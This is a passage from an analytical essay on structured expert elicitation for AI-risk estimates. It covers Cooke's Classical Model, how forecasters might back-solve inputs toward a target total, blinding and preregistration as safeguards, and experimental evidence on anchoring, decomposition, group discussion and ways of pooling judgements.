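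Cooke scored an expert's answers as a set because scoring them one at a time can reward misleading numbers. Nane and Cooke compare two forecasters who each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, from 5% to 95%. When the first says 45%, it rains 45% of the time. When the second says 45%, it rains 1% of the time, and when the second says 55%, it rains 99% of the time. The second forecaster does nearly twice as well on the Brier score, a standard rule that scores each forecast separately, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones so well. But anyone who took the second forecaster's numbers at face value would be badly misled. The Classical Model sensibly aims to give weight to experts whose numbers people can take at face value, but it gives an expert no incentive to be honest on a question that will not resolve.

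### Dependent seeds and concentrated weights

The chi-square formula also assumes that the seeds are independent. Calleo's simulation study *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (October 2026) shows what happens when they aren't. In one real panel, eight of the seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge that year could have pushed the true numbers above an expert's ranges in many of the regions, and that single surprise would have made an expert with sensible ranges look very poorly calibrated.

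Calleo simulated panels of six experts whose probabilities were correct by construction, so only about 5% of the experts should have scored below 0.05. With independent seeds, between 2.9% and 6.1% did. With the strongest dependence Calleo tried, the share was 14% for 10 seeds, 57% for 50 and 68% for 100. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the new ones mostly repeated the old ones. The 100 dependent seeds carried about as much information as 13 independent ones.

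An analyst can estimate the dependence and correct for it, which brought the 68% down to about 9%. But dependent seeds contain less evidence than independent ones, and the correction can't make up the difference. With 30 independent seeds, an expert whose medians were off by half a standard deviation scored below 0.05 in 54% of the simulations. With fairly strong dependence, that figure fell to 26%, even when the correction used the true dependence. Calleo also notes that, with one set of true values, nobody can fully separate an expert's bias from a surprise that affected all the seeds. The same ambiguity would make it hard to detect a whole panel that leaned one way, since a shared lean would look like a shared surprise.

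Calleo then ran the full model with eight experts and 20 seeds. With an optimised cut-off, almost all the weight went to one or two experts. The effective number of experts (1/Σw²), which would be 8 with equal weights, was about 1.2 to 1.5 with the optimised cut-off and roughly 3 to 4.5 without a cut-off. On new simulated questions, weights without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights, while optimised weights gained little or nothing. Researchers still disagree about how well performance weights work with real panels.

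Real panels show the same concentration. In the political violence study, one of 15 experts had 98.2% of the weight. In a study of oil and economic growth, one of six had all of it.

Suppose a hypothetical panel with the actual political violence weights judged Carlsmith's six premises. Fourteen experts give his original probabilities, while the dominant expert back-solves for 10% by raising the first five by a factor of 1.14, as in the earlier example. If the analyst averages the answers to each premise with those weights and multiplies the averages, the combined estimate is 9.9%. With equal weights, it would be 5.4%.

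This isn't quite an argument for equal weights. If one expert in five is a back-solver, and back-solvers do neither better nor worse on seed questions than anyone else, they hold a fifth of the weight on average whether weights are equal or based on seed performance. With equal weights, the estimates of nearly every large panel are slightly distorted. If one expert gets all the weight, four panels in five are unaffected, and in the fifth the published estimate is the answer a back-solver started from.

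Cooke's practice of removing experts one at a time and recomputing the pool would at least show that the result depends on one person. In the invented panel, removing the dominant expert would lower the total from 9.9% to 5.1%. The analyst could then ask that expert how they reached their answers. The drop alone wouldn't show that the expert worked backwards, because removing someone who really did know better than the other fourteen would cause the same drop.

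The analyst can tune the result too. The software has a setting called calibration power that reduces the number of seeds the formula counts. Its official guide discourages using the setting to steer results, and Calleo proposes estimating it from the data so that the analyst doesn't choose it. Even so, one expert's score in a study of terrorism ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 depending on how Calleo modelled the dependence. An analyst who had already seen that expert's target answers could find a defensible reason to include or exclude the expert. It would be safer to fix the seeds, settings and weights before looking at any target answers.

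### Different experts for different inputs

Since the weights can't show whether answers to the target questions were tuned, any protection has to come from how the analyst collects those answers. The analyst could make sure that no expert judges all the inputs. Analysts already split panels by expertise. Cooke mentions a gas study with separate panels for corrosion and the environment, although many of the environment experts were also corrosion experts. That split wasn't meant to prevent tuning, and we have to infer what it would do for a risk estimate.

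Having each expert judge only one premise keeps any one person from back-solving in the least noticeable way, which is to spread a large change over five premises in small steps. To raise Carlsmith's total to 10% alone, the alignment expert would have to raise the 0.40 to 0.78, and others on the same panel would probably ask why.

Using separate panels doesn't stop experts from biasing their answers. If the experts on five panels all think that AI risk gets too little attention, and each panel raises its answer by a factor of 1.14, the product still nearly doubles without any coordination. Experts can also guess what the other panels will say. Carlsmith's figures are public, so anyone can plug in his other five and solve for the sixth that gives the overall estimate they want.

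Splitting the panel also has a drawback. Whoever judges Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which the first four have come true. Someone must describe that world to them, and a vivid description may partly reveal the overall estimate that the split was meant to hide. The analyst who combines the estimates still sees all of them.

### Results hidden until the inputs are final

Physicists have a similar problem with results they expect in advance. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how an experimenter whose result disagrees with the accepted value looks for mistakes, finds some, and stops looking once the result agrees. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, cites a set of B-meson lifetime measurements that agreed with one another so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time.

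Blind analysis is meant to prevent this by hiding the result until the analysis is complete. Roodman describes an early example in which the physicist Dunnington measured a property of the electron that depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Physicists on a later experiment, KTeV, had their software multiply the result by 1 or −1 and add a secret constant. They could see that a correction had changed the result, but not in which direction.

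In a recent case, Stephan Schlamminger of NIST, the US standards institute, spent ten years repeating a French measurement of the gravitational constant and worried that he might unconsciously steer towards the French value. A colleague subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. When Schlamminger opened it in 2024, his result didn't match the French value. The value the team published in April 2026 is 0.0235% lower, a large gap for a physical constant.

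Blinding may also deter some claims, at least anecdotally. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, and according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on them.

The analogy to the physicists' sealed envelope breaks down partly because a forecaster can multiply six probabilities on a phone, so leaving the product off the screen prevents only accidental tuning. To reproduce the envelope, the analyst would have to withhold one of the inputs. For example, a forecaster could judge five premises while another panel's figure for the sixth stayed secret. If the forecaster knew only that the secret figure was between 0.2 and 0.8, the product would be uncertain by a factor of four, and the forecaster could hit a target of 10% only by luck.

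The other difference is that nobody can hide from the panel how their answers affect the result. Everyone knows that raising any input raises the product. The analyst could ask for the chance that things go well instead, but a forecaster who understands the question will immediately realize that a lower answer now raises the final estimate. Blinding can therefore hinder someone who wants exactly 10%, but it does very little to stop someone who just wants a higher number.

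The analyst also has to decide what happens after the reveal. For an analysis to be fully blind, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires the collaboration to accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* makes an exception for changes that people would think you stupid not to make. A strict rule would forbid coherence checks, which are sometimes right. A better rule for risk estimates would be to leave the inputs alone and publish any revised total beside them with the reasons, as Carlsmith did when he moved to more than 10%.

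Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding does more harm than good in physics, because the evidence that physicists bias their results is thin and blinding makes real errors harder to find. The KTeV physicists had to remove the secret sign early to assess their systematic errors. Blinding could make forecasters' errors harder to find too. The two superforecasters whose totals were furthest from their products may have misread a question, and seeing the product is the easiest way to catch such a mistake.

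### Inputs registered in advance

Golub also notes that blinding wasn't enough in medicine, where researchers had to register trials in advance as well. A forecaster could similarly give someone else a dated copy of the premises and inputs before calculating the total, so that any later change would be visible. Registering the list of premises before putting numbers on them would also prevent the forecaster from quietly adding a stage to bring the product down. If the *AI 2027* team had done this, nobody would have needed to reconstruct from memory how the date and the model developed.

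Registration is a weaker safeguard for judgements than for experiments. Researchers can register a trial before the data exist, so they can't fit the plan to the results. But a forecaster may already have a final estimate in mind, such as 10%, and can choose inputs that multiply to it before registering them. An analyst could make this harder by asking for one premise at a time in a supervised session and locking each answer before revealing the next question. That wouldn't help much with a forecaster who had read Carlsmith's report and knew the questions in advance.

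The analyst could also ask forecasters to register a direct estimate of the total before they see the premises. Readers could then see how closely the product matched that target. But the question might give a target to forecasters who didn't have one.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, written for psychologists, recommends blinding in addition to registration because it interrupts the feedback between results and choices of analysis. Blinding needs at least two people, one to hide the data and one to plan the analysis, so a forecaster working alone can't do it. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want scientists in many fields to adopt blind analysis, say the effects of both methods should be treated as empirical questions. That caution applies even more to using them in elicitation.

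### Seed questions with parts and a total

Each ordinary seed question covers one quantity, so the answers can't show how an expert makes several quantities fit together. An analyst could instead ask for two quantities and their product, already knowing all three answers. This is a proposal, not an established part of the Classical Model. For example, the analyst could ask how many ships passed through a canal last year, what share were tankers, and how many tankers passed through.

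Suppose there are 10,000 ships, of which 20%, or 2,000, are tankers. An expert who says 5,000 ships, 40% and 2,000 tankers has the total right but both parts wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions. That could happen once by luck, but an expert who makes unrelated errors in the two parts and then multiplies them will usually have a worse total than either part. If an expert's totals are consistently better than the parts, the expert probably got them some other way and fitted the parts to match. An expert who does this on the seed questions will also tend to miss more of the parts' true values, which lowers statistical accuracy, so in this case back-solving would reduce the expert's weight.

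An expert can produce this pattern without doing anything wrong. Someone who remembers the number of tankers from a trade report, for example, is right to adjust a shaky guess about the share. The analyst could learn more by randomly assigning half of the experts to estimate the total first and half to start with the parts. If the two groups give systematically different answers for the parts, having a total in mind is affecting the inputs. This would measure the effect across a panel without requiring experts to admit to adjusting their answers, though it wouldn't identify which of them had done so.

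The third answer in each set follows from the other two, so an analyst who scored ten sets of three as thirty independent seeds would repeat the mistake that Calleo describes. Few people care how many tankers use a canal, so even better seed questions can't show whether an expert who is scrupulous about ships will come to the AI questions with a total to defend.

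## Experiments on anchors, decomposition and group discussion

An expert who arrives with a total to defend might abandon it, or at least reveal it, when colleagues ask for reasons. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, three well-known procedures for organising that exchange, all have experts answer privately before they see anyone else's numbers, and then let them revise. Their designers were concerned about dominant colleagues, misread questions and overconfidence, but not back-solving, so we can only infer how each step would affect a target that several experts share.

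### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA step by step

In the first round of Delphi, experts answer a facilitator's questionnaire alone, so one panel member can't pass a target to another. They can still be influenced by a number they have all read beforehand. If the facilitator asks only for the inputs and keeps the dated answers, there would be a record of any later drift towards a familiar total, which could help to expose a target.

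The facilitator next circulates the panel's answers without names, often as a median and a range. This step is the most likely to spread a target total. If the summary includes the median total, panelists who came without a target now have one and can adjust their six inputs to match it. Circulating only the answers about the premises would help, although panelists could still multiply them to get a total.

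The experts then revise in private, and the facilitator repeats the cycle for a few rounds. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that feedback increasingly seems to need the experts' reasons as well as their numbers to improve judgements. Reasons also make a fitted input easier to catch, since colleagues can more easily find a mistake in an argument for 46% than in the number alone. But because the experts are anonymous, nobody has to defend a revision in person.

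SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together. They first agree on the exact question and read a shared file of evidence. If the file includes someone's published total, the whole panel has a target before anyone has made a judgment. Each expert then privately writes down a range, a median and quartiles for one quantity, and the facilitator displays all the resulting distributions. The display reveals an expert who is far from the rest, but if the whole panel shares a target, it shows only agreement, which looks reassuring.

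After the experts discuss their differences, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. This should make it harder to defend a fitted input, because such an observer would not be persuaded by the argument that the total would otherwise be too low. But the observer would hear only the arguments that participants choose to make.

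Finally, the facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answer and shows the experts what it implies, so that they can correct it. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) report in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that instant visual feedback of this kind helps the elicitation. It seems harmless for a single premise, but it would make back-solving very easy if the screen also showed the running product of all the premises.

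IDEA is named after its four steps. In the first, investigation, each expert researches the question and answers it alone. For a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. For the probability of a one-off event, they give only the first three. Hanea and colleagues ask for the bounds first so that experts don't anchor on a best guess. This order would do little to stop someone who needs an input of 0.46 to reach a chosen answer, because they can give bounds of 0.3 and 0.6 and then enter 0.46 as their best guess.

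The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them by email, online or face to face. Discussion can expose weak reasoning, but it can also spread one expert's number through the group. Each expert makes a second estimate anonymously, and the analyst combines these mathematically without asking for consensus. Dissenters can therefore keep their estimates, and comparing the two rounds shows who changed theirs. If the panel moves towards one member's number, though, the record doesn't show whether the others followed the number or the argument for it. Averaging the final estimates can't reveal whether the experts were all aiming at the same answer, because a bias they all share remains in the average.

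### Numbers already in mind

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. A forecaster who remembers a total from a respected report should find it even harder to set aside than a number from a wheel, because the total might be right.

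Falconer and colleagues warn about the same problem in real elicitations. If a facilitator mentions a value for the chance that a drug causes blood clots, the expert may start from that value and adjust it, instead of starting from what they know about the drug.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people misjudge events made of several parts. They cite an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, who let people choose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, though its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%. They also preferred the first bet to one that paid out for at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. People seem to have anchored on the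 chance of a single draw when they judged the whole bet.

Bar-Hillel's result complicates the argument about the multiple stage fallacy. When a forecaster's gut feeling about a six-step catastrophe is higher than the product of the six inputs, Yudkowsky would suspect the inputs, but Bar-Hillel's result gives a reason to suspect the gut feeling. It doesn't settle which is wrong, because Bar-Hillel told people the probability of each draw, while a forecaster has to estimate the probability of every stage and may well estimate too low. The third bet is more helpful to Soares, who thinks things could go wrong in many separate ways, because people underrated that kind of risk.

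The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get experts and superforecasters to share knowledge and persuade one another, and alongside it surveyed 912 college graduates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and that their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. The institute then showed people from the same sample some events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give their estimates as "1 in X". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

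The second survey switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so the drop can't be credited to odds alone, although people sometimes cite it that way. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number left, apparently meaning little more than "very unlikely".

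Decomposition would expose implausible inputs if a forecaster worked backwards from the median of 1 in 30 million, but not if they worked backwards from the median of 2%. To reach 2% with six premises, the forecaster needs probabilities with a geometric mean of about 52%, which would not seem odd. To reach 1 in 30 million, the geometric mean has to be less than 6%. The forecaster would have to call nearly all of Carlsmith's premises improbable, perhaps including the premise that people will have strong incentives to build useful AI systems.

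When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. A staff member, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in both groups, partly because most of the experts had already thought their views through. That seems likely, and it means that the experts whose totals change least with wording may be the ones most committed to a total.

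Reference numbers can help, too. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then revised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average. But a facilitator who withheld every number to avoid anchoring the panel would also withhold evidence. It makes more sense to show experts the base rates relevant to a premise and withhold other people's overall estimates.

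### When splitting a question helps

Experimenters have tested decomposition mostly on almanac questions. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The researchers expected decomposition to help with very large quantities that people were unsure about. The table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong, so 1 would be a perfect score.

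| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
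| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates in the millions or above, and made three of the four smaller ones worse. The median improvement on the large quantities was about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other instead of dividing them. Their reanalysis of an older experiment found a similar pattern. Decomposition cut the error factor from about 99 to 3 on six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller quantities that people broadly agreed about.

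Decomposition went wrong on the immigration question because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. Splitting the question gave them several hard questions instead of one. MacGregor and Armstrong say decomposition should help when the whole is hard to estimate, people can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors, and those errors aren't all in the same direction.

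An AI risk estimate clearly meets the first of these conditions. It may not meet the second, because Carlsmith put disempowerment at 40% and the superforecasters' final median was 5%. It will probably fail the third if the person making it is generally gloomy or cheerful about institutions. So the almanac experiments give little reason to expect an estimate built from six judged premises to be more accurate than a direct one, though decomposition may still be worth doing to find out where people disagree.

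Back-solving would also remove any gain from decomposition, because parts picked to match a bad guess multiply to the same bad guess. This was unlikely to happen in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, because the people who estimated a quantity from its parts hadn't first estimated it directly. An analyst comparing a direct total with a product could likewise get the two from different people. The comparison would be more informative than agreement between one forecaster's two estimates, provided the people judging the parts hadn't already picked up a total elsewhere.

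People seem to have little feel for numbers far outside everyday experience, so a forecaster's sense that an extreme total can't be right is weak grounds for changing an input. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier paper, co-written by Armstrong, that gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The proofreaders didn't catch the misprint, and other papers repeated it without question.

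Showing people the parts of a total can also distort their estimate of it. In the Unlikelihood Effect, people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path that leads to it, although those probabilities add up to the same total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of participants, who gave extremely low answers, accounted for much of the effect. The researchers suspected that people were misreading the probabilities. A panel's average estimate can therefore shift after the panel sees a breakdown even if most members haven't changed their minds, so an analyst should look at the individual answers.

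The way an analyst divides a question can also steer experts. Falconer and colleagues describe a bias in which people spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. An analyst who lists five routes to disaster and one to safety may therefore get a higher risk estimate than one who lists a single route to each, without asking any expert to change an estimate.

### Does discussion improve accuracy or only agreement?

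Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi panels did better than a plain average of answers from people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than groups that simply talked in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Hanea and colleagues caution that a panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

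Hanea and colleagues' evidence on IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013. Most participants whose scores changed after the discussion improved. Those who commented more, and who shared and read more material, tended to have better scores, although diligent people might forecast well without discussion. No comparison group answered twice without talking in between, so they acknowledge that a second attempt alone could explain the improvement.

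Participants also became more confident after discussion, giving narrower ranges, but the change had no clear connection with how active they had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing one another's ranges, rather than hearing the arguments, made people more confident. If so, this is a particular problem for a panel with a shared target, because its members would gain confidence from an agreement that existed before the discussion.

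More encouragingly, Hanea and colleagues found that the dependence between answers within a group was effectively the same before and after discussion. If discussion had mainly spread participants' numbers, the answers should have become more alike, beyond what the events themselves would explain. But few participants can have arrived attached to a particular probability of Öcalan's release, so their groups had few preferred answers to spread.

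The tournament on existential risk brought together people with strong prior views and offered prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this movement, because the news changed during those months and many experts dropped out.

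Discussion therefore didn't lead either camp to adopt the other's total, and it changed few totals. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. It was then clear that the expert had borrowed the total, but the two sides made no further progress. Karger also saw people update after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, which seems more likely to happen with a premise than with a total.

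The institute cannot wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for being right, so the tournament also asked them to predict what other groups would say. Karger described a test of this method on questions that would soon resolve. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. The method can therefore improve accuracy on short-range questions, but superforecasters' totals on AI risk are public, so there it would reward people for starting from a known total.

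### Weighting judges by coherence

If coherent judges know more, an analyst could give them more weight, and a total that fits its inputs would be a reason to trust the forecaster more. Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked people for logically related probabilities, such as the probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false. They then adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

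That is a large gain by the standards of the field. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes the improvement from more advanced methods over equal weighting as marginal in the older literature it reviews. The gain is reason enough not to treat consistency between parts and total as a fault. Someone who gives 70% to a statement and 60% to its opposite has probably misunderstood something or isn't paying attention, so it makes sense to trust that person less.

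Coherence is informative in such a test because people aren't trying to be coherent. Anyone who knows that the analyst will check can use a calculator to make their answers consistent. Most of Good Judgment's first-round reviewers gave totals that matched their products, so weighting by coherence would have done little to distinguish them. It would also have given low weight to Kokotajlo, who openly corrected his total for a bias. To learn anything from coherence, an analyst would have to spread the related questions through a long session, or ask them weeks apart, and score the answers before anyone reconciled them.

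### From almanac questions to catastrophes

These experiments mostly involved students, online volunteers and amateur forecasters, who answered questions with known answers and had nothing at stake. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* says intelligence analysts have been highly successful at forecasting, but for events in the near future. Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their findings hold in groups whose members seek status or guard information. Experts on AI risk have public positions and colleagues who will read the result, so they may find it harder than volunteers do to change an estimate.

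*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for forecasters to extrapolate, and that they have no theory from which to deduce a probability. If that's right, showing that a protocol works on car accidents does little to show that it works on AI. Karger accepts that it's hard to generalize from one to the other, but thinks researchers could approach the problem in stages. They could start with deaths from lightning this year, where last year's figures are a good guide, then move on to lightning deaths in 50 years, where those figures are less relevant. The last stage would still involve a question with no base rate.

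Experimenters can more easily study whether a target changes the inputs, because they don't need to know the true risk. Yet no published experiment appears to have given people a total and then measured how they adjusted the parts. The closest are the anchoring experiments, which measure only how an anchor changes a single answer.

Such an experiment could use real experts and Carlsmith's premises without deceiving anyone. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would read that one published estimate is about 1%, and half that another is about 10%. All of them would then estimate the probability of each of the six premises, and the experimenter would compare the two groups' products. Suppose that experts' products typically differ by a factor of ten. If experts fully adjusted their probabilities to match the total they had read, about 17 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting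 the effect. If the total had only a quarter of that influence (on a logarithmic scale), the experiment would need about 250 in each group, because each probability would be only about 10% higher in the group shown the higher estimate, such as 0.44 instead of 0.40. Few panels of AI experts are that large, and many experts would already have a total of their own, which the experimenter can't assign at random.

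## Tests of pooling methods on questions with known answers

Researchers know much more about how accurate pooled judgements are than about how a target changes them. Every Classical Model study records the experts' answers to its seed questions along with the true values, and Roger Cooke has put this data online. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of pooling using 49 studies conducted since 2006. In these studies, 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects such as food-borne disease, volcanoes and ice sheets. Each expert answered only their own panel's questions, most often ten.

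### Pooling medians or pooling distributions

The simplest way to get one number from a panel is to average the experts' medians. An analyst can instead average their whole distributions, weighting the experts equally or by performance, and take the median of the result. For each question, Cooke and his co-authors divided the error of the averaged medians by the error of each alternative, then took the geometric mean of the ratios across questions. They left out ten questions on which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, because the ratio would have been infinite. On this measure, the errors from averaging medians were 1.46 times as large as those from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from averaging them with performance weights.

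They describe these results as improvements of 46% and 65%, which are reductions in error of about 32% and 39%. Equal weighting's errors were only about 1.13 times those of performance weighting (1.65/1.46), so most of the gain came from pooling distributions, which requires no seed questions. An earlier draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also showed a small gap between the two kinds of weights, with improvements of 43% and 29%.

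One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but barely change the median of a pooled distribution. Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can also produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

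Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that across the 49 panels, the averaged medians were wrong by an average of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A few enormous misses dominate the first figure. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that such misses are normal for experts' point forecasts. The errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to keep the average from stabilizing as forecasts are added. Adding experts then makes the averaged point forecast worse, whereas a larger and more diverse panel improves statistical accuracy when experts give distributions.

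*Fat tails* can also refer to a milder pattern. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* fits a family of curves to judgement errors and finds that most fall between a normal distribution and one with slightly fatter tails than the double exponential. The average of such errors converges as more are included. Cooke's percentage errors can become very large when the true value is tiny, but he found that their running average kept growing even after he dropped true values below 0.1.

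Cooke and his colleagues didn't test the median of the experts' medians, which would also resist wild guesses and which Good Judgment used for its AI forecasts. The warning about point forecasts also doesn't apply directly to Carlsmith's premises, because those are yes-or-no questions. An expert who gives a premise 40% has stated a complete distribution, with 40% on yes and 60% on no. A panel that averages its probabilities is therefore already pooling distributions, so it can't gain another 46% by switching to that method.

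### Testing weights on questions they haven't seen

The 65% figure comes from an in-sample test, which evaluates the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. This gives performance weighting an advantage, though perhaps a small one here, since the Classical Model doesn't directly score how close medians are to the truth. Equal weights don't depend on the answers, so the 46% figure doesn't have this problem.

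An out-of-sample test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers rarely become available. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) split the seed questions instead. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each choice, they calculated weights from the eight, scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the other two, and averaged the results.

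Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies in-sample and in 26 of 33 out-of-sample. If the methods were equally good, an out-of-sample result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand tries. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42.

The San Diego study shows why out-of-sample tests matter. Its performance-weighted pool beat equal weights in-sample, 0.61 to 0.36, but scored less than half as well as equal weights out-of-sample.

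Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions because weights based on fewer questions vary more. This choice strengthened the result, but performance weighting still did better in 22 of the 33 studies when they used half the seed questions, and in at least 19 at every split they tried.

A "win" means a higher product of statistical accuracy and information. In the 49 studies, performance-weighted pools averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy on the held-back questions, while equally weighted pools averaged 0.54. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Performance weighting won overall because it was more informative. In the earlier 33 studies, its information score was about twice as high, which means its ranges were roughly half as wide.

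Narrower ranges are valuable if they contain the true answers often enough, but two held-back questions are a weak test of that. An overconfident pool can easily do well on two questions by luck, while its narrow ranges improve its score every time. Colson and Cooke point out that the small test set handicaps both pools equally. But a small set still penalizes overconfidence less, relative to the reward for narrow ranges, than a larger one would. The wins are therefore better evidence that performance weighting gives narrower ranges than that users can trust those ranges.

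Colson and Cooke cite out-of-sample work by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from splitting 62 studies in every possible way, so they are far from independent.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether performance weighting predicts better than equal weighting. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found that it had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

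Cooke objects that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pooled chance of the missing tail falls to 32%. Holding back two seed questions should cause some of the same bias, so Colson and Cooke's 26 wins may slightly understate the advantage.

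The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts had all the weight on some splits of the questions and none on others. Cooke and his co-authors accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

### Good calibration and small errors

Nane and Cooke compared more pooling methods on the same 49 studies. The table's first two columns give medians across panels, and the last gives the typical percentage error, measured by the geometric mean. All the weights come from the same questions used to score the methods.

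| Pool | Statistical accuracy | Information | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Performance weights, no cut-off | 0.39 | 0.71 | 90% |
| Performance weights, optimised cut-off | 0.55 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Item weights, no cut-off | 0.49 | 0.94 | 73% |
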